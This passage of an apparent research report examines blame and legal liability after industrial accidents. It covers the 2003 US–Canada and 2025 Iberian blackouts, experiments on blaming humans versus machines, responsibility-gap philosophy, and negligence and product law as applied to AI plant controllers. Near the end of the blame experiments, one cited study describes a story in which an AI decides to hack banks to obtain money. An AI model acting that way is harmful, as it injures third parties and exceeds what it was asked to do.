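| 12:15 p.m. | The regional coordinator's computer model of the grid stopped giving usable results | Nothing, since the model ran elsewhere |
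| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software failed | No new alarms, and no warning that the alarms had failed |
| 3:05 p.m. | A major power line sagged into a tree and shut off while carrying 44% of its rated load | No alarm |
| 3:32 p.m. | A second line did the same at 88% | No alarm |
| 3:41 p.m. | A third line did the same at 93% | No alarm, but phone calls reporting trouble |
| 4:06 p.m. | Relays shut off a fourth line, and failures spread across the region within minutes | Too little time to respond |

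Automatic relays disconnected all four lines. The relays on the first three operated correctly, because current was flowing through a tree. The relay on the fourth responded to low voltage and heavy current that resembled a short circuit, although there was none. Human operators could have reduced the load on the remaining lines at any point before the fourth line was disconnected, and FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do so.

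The operators did not know they needed to act, because there were no alarms on the screen and the grid looked healthy. They discounted callers who reported otherwise. Operators normally check worrying calls against the control system, and that afternoon its display seemed inconsistent with what the callers reported.

The company's computer staff knew more than the operators did. They learned from an automatic page that a server had failed, and they restarted it at 3:08 p.m. But they did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working again, and the alarms were still down. No operator told them about the problem until about 3:42 p.m., almost an hour and a half after the alarms had failed.

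The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to monitor the grid across several utilities, including FirstEnergy. One of its analysts had switched off a timer that ran the grid model every five minutes so that he or she could fix an error in the model. The analyst fixed the error but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 2:40 p.m., but the model then failed again because it lacked information about a line that had gone out of service. It was working properly by 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the failures began to spread. Until then, MISO lacked a reliable picture of the grid that might have helped it correct FirstEnergy's false one.

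The Task Force grouped the causes under four headings. FirstEnergy did not adequately understand its system's weaknesses, recognise that the system's condition was getting worse, or trim its trees properly, and the regional coordinators did not give effective support. According to the Task Force, cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That would have been about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost.

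As with the distillation column, the operators had a time budget, which was the 24 minutes between the loss of the third line and the loss of the fourth. A control room that knew its situation and had a plan ready could have deliberately blacked out part of a city in that time, though this is a drastic step. These operators believed that nothing was wrong, so the time was of no use to them.

The alarm software's failure helps to explain why a local problem spread, but not why it began. The software failed 51 minutes before the first line touched a tree. Working alarms would not have kept the line off the tree, but they would have given the operators an hour's notice. BTW Media criticises retellings that reduce a long chain of failures in planning, maintenance and monitoring to one defective application.

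NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) goes further and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and inaction of "individuals, groups, and organizations". This is a sensible way to find things to fix, because people chose the software and were in charge of the trees. It is less convincing as an account of causation, since a software failure can be a cause even when people are responsible for it. NERC's wording also includes individuals, so the finding did not clear FirstEnergy's operators, whereas the Royal Commission had cleared Ward. The operators had received phone calls that contradicted their screens, and a more suspicious operator might have asked why no alarms were coming in.

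FirstEnergy paid no fine under the grid's reliability rules because the rules were voluntary. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that the Task Force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory. Congress passed a law to do so in 2005.

AI tools that sort or explain alarms could fail in the same way. If the operator's screen showed only what the tool passed on, a lack of new alarms could mean either that the grid was running normally or that the tool had stalled. A test alarm every few minutes would reveal a stall, but it would not show that a running tool had started to rank urgent alarms as minor, which is a more likely fault in software that has learned from past data. Operators would need some way to see the original alarms without going through the AI.

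### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, some of them for as long as 16 hours. The problem was excess voltage, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators.)

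Voltage on a large grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lines supply it when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise then. Power stations can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

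Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing:

Q = P · tan φ

P is the power the plant produces, Q is the reactive power it absorbs, and φ is an angle that stays constant when the plant's power factor is fixed. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, tan φ is about 0.2. A group of plants that cut their output by 500 megawatts would then absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, so the voltage would rise while the plants were doing less to hold it down.

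The sequence below combines the timings in Power Magazine's summary with those in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026):

| Time | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillated twice. Spain cut its exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage | Grid operators in Spain and France |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power | The plants' own controllers |
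| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada shut off, taking 355 MW with it | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz | Automatic equipment |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces | Automatic equipment |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and emergency systems cut off customers | Automatic defence systems |
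| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France shut off | Automatic protection |

Operators made the early decisions, but nearly all the later ones were automated. A transformer near Granada failed only 57 seconds after the final rise in voltage began, and 22 seconds later the Iberian grid was losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid.

Spanish operators still switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was low for a time, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. They had no time to connect the rest. According to pv magazine, they also lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required from generators and what the generators delivered. It would be hard to blame anyone in the control room for failing to diagnose the problem and connect more reactors in under a minute.

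### The dispute over voltage control

Some people first suspected renewable energy. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) recalls that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and the planned closure of its nuclear plants. One argument was that solar panels lack inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in frequency. The expert panel tested this in simulations, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes its conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia. Renewable plants did contribute through the way they handled voltage, but they were following Spanish rules when they used a fixed power factor.

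Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, blamed the generators. In its June 2025 report, the company argued that some plants had disconnected when they should have stayed on, and that conventional power stations had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It had planned the day "always assuming that all groups" would meet their obligations. It said its own reactors had operated correctly.

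The Spanish government's report, also from June 2025, spread the blame more widely. According to Strategic Energy, the report agreed that some generators had disconnected without technical justification, before the voltage reached the legal threshold. It also found that too few conventional plants had been available to control voltage. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten, but one became unavailable the evening before and the company decided not to replace it.

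In October, Red Eléctrica (2025) added that the first disconnections had happened on networks it did not run, while its own grid was within the legal limit of 435 kilovolts. That limit was part of the problem. Most of Europe keeps comparable lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts. In Spain, the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its limit while generators were about to disconnect, as they were entitled to do, so Red Eléctrica's claim could be true without showing that the grid was safe.

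The European expert panel's final report, published in March 2026, supported parts of each side's case. Several large conventional generators had reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and many plants had protection settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. But the rules did not specify how quickly conventional generators had to respond, and generators paid no penalty for falling short. The panel also criticised the manual reactors and the wide voltage range. Thirteen of its 23 recommendations dealt with the root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

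The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, assumed that generators would control voltage as required, and the generators relied on it to keep voltage within a range their equipment could tolerate. A similar dispute could easily follow an accident with an AI controller. The company running the plant might say that the supplier had promised a reliable system, and the supplier might answer that the company had promised to supervise it. Relying on another party is a reasonable defence only if somebody was checking that the party did its part, and Red Eléctrica could not see in real time whether the generators were complying.

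Earlier warnings weaken the case that nobody could have expected trouble. A presentation in the records of Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados, showed that disconnections of generators and customers had grown by a factor of 4.5 between 2021 and 2023. Excess voltage also disconnected equipment on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. At another hearing of the parliamentary inquiry, a speaker said that several companies, including the utility Iberdrola, had warned Red Eléctrica about abnormal voltages and oscillations in the days before the blackout and that morning. Such warnings affect how much blame is deserved, but companies that were themselves under investigation had good reason to publicise them.

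Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, whose 49 members came from across Europe. One member was from Red Eléctrica and three were from the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator. Both bodies had an interest in the outcome, since Red Eléctrica ran the grid and the CNMC had confirmed the 435-kilovolt limit to the panel. Neither probably controlled the conclusions, given the mixed membership and outside leadership.

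The panel said it was not assigning liability or responsibility, but news reports described it as dividing responsibility among the grid operator, the generators and the regulations. That description is fair only if "responsibility" means having helped cause the accident.

### Sanctions and claims after the Iberian blackout

On 17 April 2026, the CNMC opened formal proceedings against Red Eléctrica, Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and Repsol. *Spain's watchdog probes major energy companies over historic blackout* (Lombardi and Serafinko, 2026) reported that the CNMC had found evidence of rule-breaking over extended periods. A week later the CNMC added fifteen proceedings, bringing the total to 35, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings*.

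The total later rose to 56 cases, three of them for "very serious" offences. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* reported that one of these three was against Red Eléctrica and the other two were against companies that run nuclear plants. The nuclear industry's association replied that the cases against its members were unrelated to the blackout. That may be correct, because a regulator that examines a whole industry after an accident will find breaches that did not contribute to it. A fine for one of these breaches would not settle who caused the blackout.

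By early December 2026, the regulator had calculated its first proposed fines, which were for minor offences, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The maximum for each is €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) had reported that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. The most important decision about legal responsibility was therefore still to come more than a year and a half after the blackout.

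In a separate decision, the CNMC had already cut Red Eléctrica's performance payment for 2025 by 84%, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The reasons were heavy use of gas plants to stabilise the grid and forecasting errors, so the cut was not a judgment on the blackout, which happened the same year.

The regulator called the recovery of power "swift and effective" but found that some power stations in the emergency plan were unavailable when Red Eléctrica called on them. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that nobody had ever tested the whole restoration process. A Spanish consumers' organisation has been helping customers of the main energy companies to demand compensation.

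### What would change if an AI had been in control

The published accounts of the AI controllers at Yokkaichi and elsewhere describe only normal operation, so the three older cases have to serve as a guide to how an accident inquiry would treat such a controller.

An AI controller's settings would be harder to check. The Iberian panel could compare a generator's protection threshold with the one in the rules and find that the plant had disconnected too early. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no single threshold that explains why it closed a valve. Investigators would need the exact version of the AI that was running, the readings it received and the limits that applied at the time. The expert Wilden interviewed thought that most utilities could not reconstruct this information.

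If the records did exist, investigators could feed the AI the same readings again, correct one false reading, and see whether its decision changed. This test is impossible with people. The Royal Commission could not replay the morning at Longford with a better-trained crew. The test would work only if the plant had saved the version of the AI that was running at the time of the accident, because an AI that kept learning afterward would no longer be the same controller.

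Obtaining records from several companies can also be slow. The Iberian panel wanted a permanent system for sharing data so that legal negotiations would not delay the next investigation. It also recommended that companies be able to hand over standard records within 24 hours of a major event. AI suppliers may be even more reluctant to share records, because the records could reveal how a valuable product works.

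More automation is sometimes the right response to an accident. The panel recommended automatic control of the shunt reactors because people had been too slow. This would not require AI, since a fixed rule could connect a reactor when voltage passes a threshold. Responsibility for switching would then move from the operator on shift to whoever wrote and tested the rule, and the operators' written duties would have to change to reflect that.

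### First blame and final findings

| Accident | Early blame | Final finding | Time people had to act | Penalties by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longford, 1998 | Esso blamed a panel operator | Esso had not given its staff the knowledge they needed | About four hours | A$2 million fine |
| United States and Canada, 2003 | Officials blamed the other country, and others later blamed alarm software | Poor understanding, monitoring and tree trimming at FirstEnergy, and weak support from regional coordinators | One hour after the first major line failed | None under the voluntary rules |
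| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Red Eléctrica blamed generators, and some commentators blamed renewables | Many interacting faults in voltage control, with no finding on liability | Less than a minute after the final rise in voltage began | First fines proposed but not final |

The early explanations were too narrow, though some were partly right. The alarm software in Ohio did fail, and some Spanish generators did disconnect too soon. The people offering these explanations often had something to gain. Esso's explanation would have reduced the company's fault, and Red Eléctrica's pointed to other companies. Only Longford fits the familiar story in which an employer blames an operator and an inquiry clears the operator. In Ohio the inquiry found failings in the control room, and in Spain the main dispute was between companies.

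The operators at Longford had about four hours to prevent the accident and those in Ohio had an hour, but the extra time did not make prevention easier. The Longford operators lacked the knowledge they needed to intervene, and the Ohio operators lacked the evidence. An investigator who asks only whether there was time to intervene would judge both groups too harshly.

The final findings deserve some scepticism as well. Large inquiries look for causes that somebody can fix, such as training, rules and equipment, so they may give too little weight to an individual's carelessness. They also work with hindsight, which can make a neglected warning look more obvious than it was.

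Three selected cases cannot show how often people blame the wrong party. All three caused enormous losses, which is why governments paid for long investigations. Estimating how often blame is misplaced would require a sample of ordinary accidents, including those in which everyone immediately accepted "operator error" as the cause. When a batch of product is ruined and the employer blames the control room operator, the government usually doesn't investigate whether the employer is right.

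## Whom do people blame, and who deserves it?

In experiments with imaginary accidents, people tend to blame a person more than a machine when both fail to prevent the accident. The dairy questionnaire suggested the same, but it had only five respondents, and most of the larger experiments concern cars and hospitals. These results don't show whether the person deserves the blame. Some philosophers think AI will cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Others think somebody has nearly always taken an unreasonable risk, though often not the operator.

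### Watching someone else use an alert system

Managers and investigators judge an operator's work from outside. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested whether observers judge an operator's responsibility differently from the operator. They paired 60 engineering students. One student in each pair sorted items into intact and defective with help from an alert system, as in their earlier laboratory study, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair did 100 trials with a weak system, which was only as good as the student, and 100 with a much better one. Both students then rated the human's contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

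| | Weak system | Strong system | Fall, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share measured from the student's choices | 81% | 49% | 32 |
| Rating by the student doing the task | 4.5 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Rating by the student watching | 4.2 | 3.1 | 18 |

Everyone saw that the human contributed less with the strong system, but the watchers' ratings fell only about half as far as they should have. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame users who were right to trust a system. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because with the strong system the watchers came closer to the measured share of 49% than the students doing the task did. The watchers' average rating converts to about 35 out of 100, and that of the students doing the task to 25. Those students had interfered more than they realised.

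The two roles also led to different views of the weak system. The students doing the task rated its ability below their own, although the two were equally able. Watchers who saw the weak system first rated it at least as highly as the student. So an operator and a manager could honestly disagree about whether a bad shift was due to a poor alarm system or a poor operator.

The questions were about how much the person had relied on the alerts, not whether anyone deserved blame. Also, 40% of the items were defective, whereas faults in a plant are much rarer.

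### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the standby driver in these cases, whether it was a person or a machine.

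In other stories the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, much as the column's operator did nothing while the AI cut the outflow. Both drivers had now made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra points for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories about cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
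| 2 | 382 | The same, with single-driver cars for comparison | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same articles, with a nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

The first three studies combined ratings of blame and causal responsibility. The machine also received a lower rating when a person was in the car. In study 2, a machine driving alone scored 75.6 for failing to swerve, while a machine with a human on standby scored 59.5 for the same failure.

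Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers for this reason, and they suggest that safety regulation may have to make up for it. That prediction is shaky because the effect is small. In Study 5, which had the sample most like a jury pool, the human's extra blame was under three points. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with one another.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a much larger difference. They had 250 people read about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, yet rated them about 10 points more responsible than attentive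 ones. They did not shift any responsibility to the manufacturer, whose estimated rating was about 56 points below the driver's.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because less ability should mean less responsibility. The participants had a point about the entertainment system, since people do not usually escape blame by making themselves unable to help. But they judged daydreamers just as harshly, and anyone's mind wanders after watching a machine for a long time. The study deliberately left "responsible" open to its legal, causal, moral and role senses, so some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job.

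Some experiments do not find that people go easier on machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. Similarly, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when one party in a story asked for money and the other decided to get it by hacking banks, people blamed the hacker more, whether human or AI. The machines in Awad and Levine's stories shared one car with a person, which may explain the difference. If so, people may judge an AI more strictly when it seems to be acting on its own.

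### Approving, watching and being out of the loop

An operator may have to approve each of an AI's decisions, may watch and step in when necessary, or may have no part in them once the system is running. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports an experiment in which 260 people read about one of these arrangements in a hospital. An AI wrongly classified an incoming patient as low priority, and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

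Participants rated the nurse about the same for approving as for watching. That rating changed greatly, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, only when the nurse was out of the loop. The ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed in that arrangement, but by less. The AI's rating stayed about the same in all three arrangements.

Other experiments also suggest that people notice large changes in control. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible for a supervised AI than for a fully autonomous one, but held everyone else connected with the AI less responsible when it was supervised. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which concerned a legal decision, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7 as the AI's role grew, and the AI's rose from 2.0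 to 4.8.

Plants and regulators pay much more attention to the difference between approving and watching. If a refinery stopped asking its operators to approve each change, they would lose the chance to object beforehand, but the public might blame them just as much after an accident. The hospital result may not carry over to a refinery, because a nurse can look at the patient, whereas the column's operator depends on the same sensor as the AI.

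### Matthias's responsibility gap

A judgment can be unfair even when most people share it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that it may be unjust to blame anyone for what a learning machine does.

The argument starts from two conditions for responsibility. A person must have control, meaning the ability to choose among real alternatives, and must know the relevant facts. With a machine, that includes being able to foresee what it will do. Somebody usually meets both conditions for an ordinary machine. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so a person who uses it as described takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

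A learning machine does not fit this arrangement, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this or warned the owner in a manual. Matthias also gives examples of machines that are too fast or too complicated for anyone to supervise, including the computer controlling a nuclear power plant. It is unfair to blame anyone for what such a machine does if nobody has enough control over it.

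There is no gap in the distillation column fire as first described, because the maintenance manager knew about the faulty sensor. Suppose instead that nobody did:

| Party | Control | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Had an off switch, but no sign that it was time to use it | None, because the level display was wrong |
| Engineers who set the ranges | Could have capped the total change in outflow | Could foresee that a sensor might drift, but not when |
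| The AI's developers | Could have tested the AI with false readings | Could foresee that the AI would act on them |
| Company | Could have bought a second sensor or kept the old controllers | Could foresee that some faults would get past the AI |

Whether this is a gap depends on how precisely people had to foresee the accident. Nobody could have predicted these cuts to the outflow on this particular night. But sensors drift all the time, and an engineer doesn't need to know how the AI weighs its inputs to see that a false level reading will lead to the wrong flow. If foreseeing that kind of accident is enough, the engineers and developers meet both conditions.

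A real responsibility gap would need a more unusual accident. Suppose the engineers had tested the AI with drifting sensors, capped the total change and installed an independent alarm, but the AI still made a series of permitted changes that upset the column in a way no simulation had shown. It would be hard to name anyone who should have known better. Such accidents are possible, but they are a small part of what Matthias's argument covers.

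Two of its assumptions also fit process plants poorly. Matthias thinks useful machines must keep learning while they work, which makes errors unavoidable, but the AI at Yokkaichi learned on a simulator before it took control. He also thinks society cannot do without learning machines because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs, but the operators at Yokkaichi had previously adjusted the valves by hand. A company that replaces a workable method to save steam has chosen to take a risk, and it can answer for that choice even if it could not predict the accident.

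### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

People may blame someone even when nobody deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, this can happen by accident or on purpose.

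A responsibility gap could help create a moral crumple zone. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites the philosopher John Danaher's point that people who want to blame someone but find no suitable target may look for a scapegoat.

Esso's treatment of James Ward at Longford fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone well, although the Royal Commission rejected the company's case. The Ohio control room in 2003 is harder to judge. Its operators discounted phone calls reporting trouble, so some blame may have been fair. The term applies only to operators who were blamed despite having little actual control. If it covered every operator who was blamed, it would excuse carelessness.

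A liability sink is a person who ends up facing the legal claims for a system's failures. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the term to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. Fotheringham and Smith argue in *Accidental injustice* that courts in England and Wales would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects, even though the AI shares in the decisions. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors bots and the buck* quotes the professional body Medical Protection, which says doctors may face a claim if they reject the AI's advice and things go wrong, or if they follow bad advice. Operators at the dairy were in much the same position.

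An operator can be a moral crumple zone without being a liability sink. After a refinery fire, the employer would usually pay the damages, but the operator could still lose their job and reputation.

### Tracking and tracing

Designers can try to prevent both the gap and the scapegoating by making sure somebody has enough control to deserve the responsibility. The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

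*Tracking* requires the system, including the people and procedures around the AI, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature but not humidity.

An engineer could test the column for tracking by taking one reason that should matter, such as a contractor working below the relief valve, and checking whether anything changes when the contractor arrives. The AI has no input for contractors, so it would carry on. But if the plant's rules narrowed the AI's range whenever someone was working there, the system as a whole would track that reason. The drifted sensor also caused a failure of tracking, because the amount of liquid mattered and the AI was using a reading that no longer reflected it.

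*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or works with the system have a proper technical and moral understanding of it. To check this, the engineer could list everyone involved and ask what each understands. Perhaps a process engineer knows that the AI relies on a single level sensor but thinks of safety as somebody else's job, while the shift supervisor feels responsible for the crew's safety but has never heard about the sensor. The condition fails because neither has the full understanding, though they might fix this just by talking to each other.

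An off switch does not guarantee either condition, so the theory does not treat formal control as actual control. Its weak point is deciding whose reasons count. A production planner may want more yield while the supervisor wants a wider safety margin, and an AI that tracks one person's reasons will not satisfy the other's. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how to identify the relevant person and acknowledge that some critics find the whole concept ill-defined.

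Ordinary people seem to apply these conditions only in part. In the second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, 520 people read versions of the hospital story in which the system either met both conditions or violated them. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system violated the conditions, but the violations explained only about 2% and 3% of the variation in those ratings and had no detectable effect on the nurse's rating. Participants evidently saw that the IT staff and the board had designed or chosen a bad system, but they did not excuse the nurse who had to use it.

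### Four gaps under one name

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. The examples here are invented:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone at the refinery took reasonable care, and the column still caught fire |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The operator cannot tell the injured contractor why the outflow fell |
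| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A state-owned grid company cannot tell parliament why its software cut off a district |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and act on their duty to prevent harm | The AI's developers think only about yield and leave safety to the plant |

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Better records could close both accountability gaps without making anyone culpable. The gap in active responsibility exists before any accident, so a company can look for it and correct it.

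Large organisations, like learning machines, can cause these gaps. They have long spread decisions over so many people that no single person seems to be at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Iberian blackout raised the same problem.

### What the sceptics deny

The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021), arguing that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks when such gaps would occur and why they would be a problem. Sebastian Köhler and colleagues argue that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of cases. A person can be negligent without predicting the particular harm. For example, a drunk driver is not excused by not knowing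 whom the car will hit.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may cause some harm for which nobody is culpable, but they do not find this alarming. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the argument, society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. It can accept such harm from AI too if designers keep the total risk, and the risk to each person, as low as they can.

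Matthias accepts cases of this kind too. In one example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss and society bears it. So both sides agree that some accidents are nobody's fault, but they differ over how many more of them AI will cause and how much that matters.

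Some of the remaining dispute is about what "responsible" means. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, with many people responsible for the same harm. Suppose the contractor was burned in the accident that no simulation had predicted. If "responsible" means owing the contractor an explanation and help, the company, the engineers and the developers could all be responsible. Matthias could agree and still say that none of them deserves blame. The two views conflict only if both writers use "responsible" to mean deserving blame.

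Matthias and the sceptics disagree about foresight. Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted the machine's specific behaviour, while the sceptics ask whether anyone took an unreasonable risk. The sceptics' test seems better for the column because it fits how people judge other dangerous activities and would not let a company avoid blame by choosing a machine that nobody understands.

Their test depends on knowing what reasonable care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people disagree about exactly this for AI, so the comparison with bridges assumes an answer. Engineers have built bridges for centuries and agree on a good deal about how to do it, whereas AI has controlled chemical plants directly for only a few years. A developer who never tested for sensor drift might point out that no accepted standard required it, and a critic might reply that any process engineer would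 have thought of it.

The two sides also disagree about what harm a gap would do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care and that victims will be less likely to get compensation. Neither has to happen, since insurance can pay an injured contractor when nobody is at fault, and a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to prevent them. But the contractor may also want someone to admit fault, which nobody can honestly do if everyone took reasonable care.

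## How do courts divide liability among operator, employer and maker?

A court can order a company to pay an injured person even when nobody is morally to blame, and can deny compensation even when somebody is. Courts have had few chances to apply their rules to an AI that runs industrial equipment, so they would start from doctrines much older than AI. Under these doctrines, liability usually falls first on the employer, and on the AI's maker if the product was defective. Operators seldom pay damages themselves. The details vary by country and by American state.

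### Negligence and the employer

A person is liable for negligence if they owed someone a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused harm as a result. After the distillation column fire, the burned contractor's lawyers would probably start with the maintenance manager, who had known about the drifting sensor for six weeks. Negligence by the operator would be harder to prove. The court would ask what a reasonable operator would have done with the same screens and false level reading, and many operators would have dealt with the alarm on the other unit first.

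For the engineers and developers, the dispute would be about which precautions were worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second level sensor costs $40,000 and a fire costs $20 million. If the sensor would prevent a 1 in 200 chance of fire, P × L is $100,000 and leaving it out was negligent. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, P × L is only $20,000 and it was not. Juries rarely do this sum explicitly, but lawyers argue about its terms, and for a new kind of AI nobody has the accident records that would settle P.

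Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. The refinery company would therefore be liable for the manager's delay even if its directors did not know about the sensor. But the doctrine applies only if an employee was negligent, and an AI is not legally an employee. If the AI's cuts to the outflow were the only mistake, the contractor would have to show that the company itself was negligent, for example by letting the AI depend on one sensor.

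In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a customer. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable.

### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a product's maker, often without proving that the maker was careless. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any use the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous.

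Ordinary consumers have no expectations about refinery controllers, so the second test would suit the column case better. The contractor could point to a cheap alternative, an AI that compares inflow with outflow and stops when the difference does not match the level reading. The maker could answer that such an AI would also stop whenever a flow meter drifted, and that needless stops are dangerous too. Florida courts also judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. That date may be hard to determine for software that the maker changes every month.

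A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. The maker of the column's AI might have a duty to warn that the AI relied on a single level sensor, unless a court thought the danger was obvious. The danger may well be obvious to a process engineer who reads the manual but not to an operator who never sees it.

Product claims have two other limits in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and they generally refuse to compensate a business through product liability for purely financial losses. The refinery would therefore usually have to seek compensation for lost production under its contract with the supplier. After the Longford explosion, a court in Victoria similarly held that Esso owed its customers no duty of care over purely financial losses.

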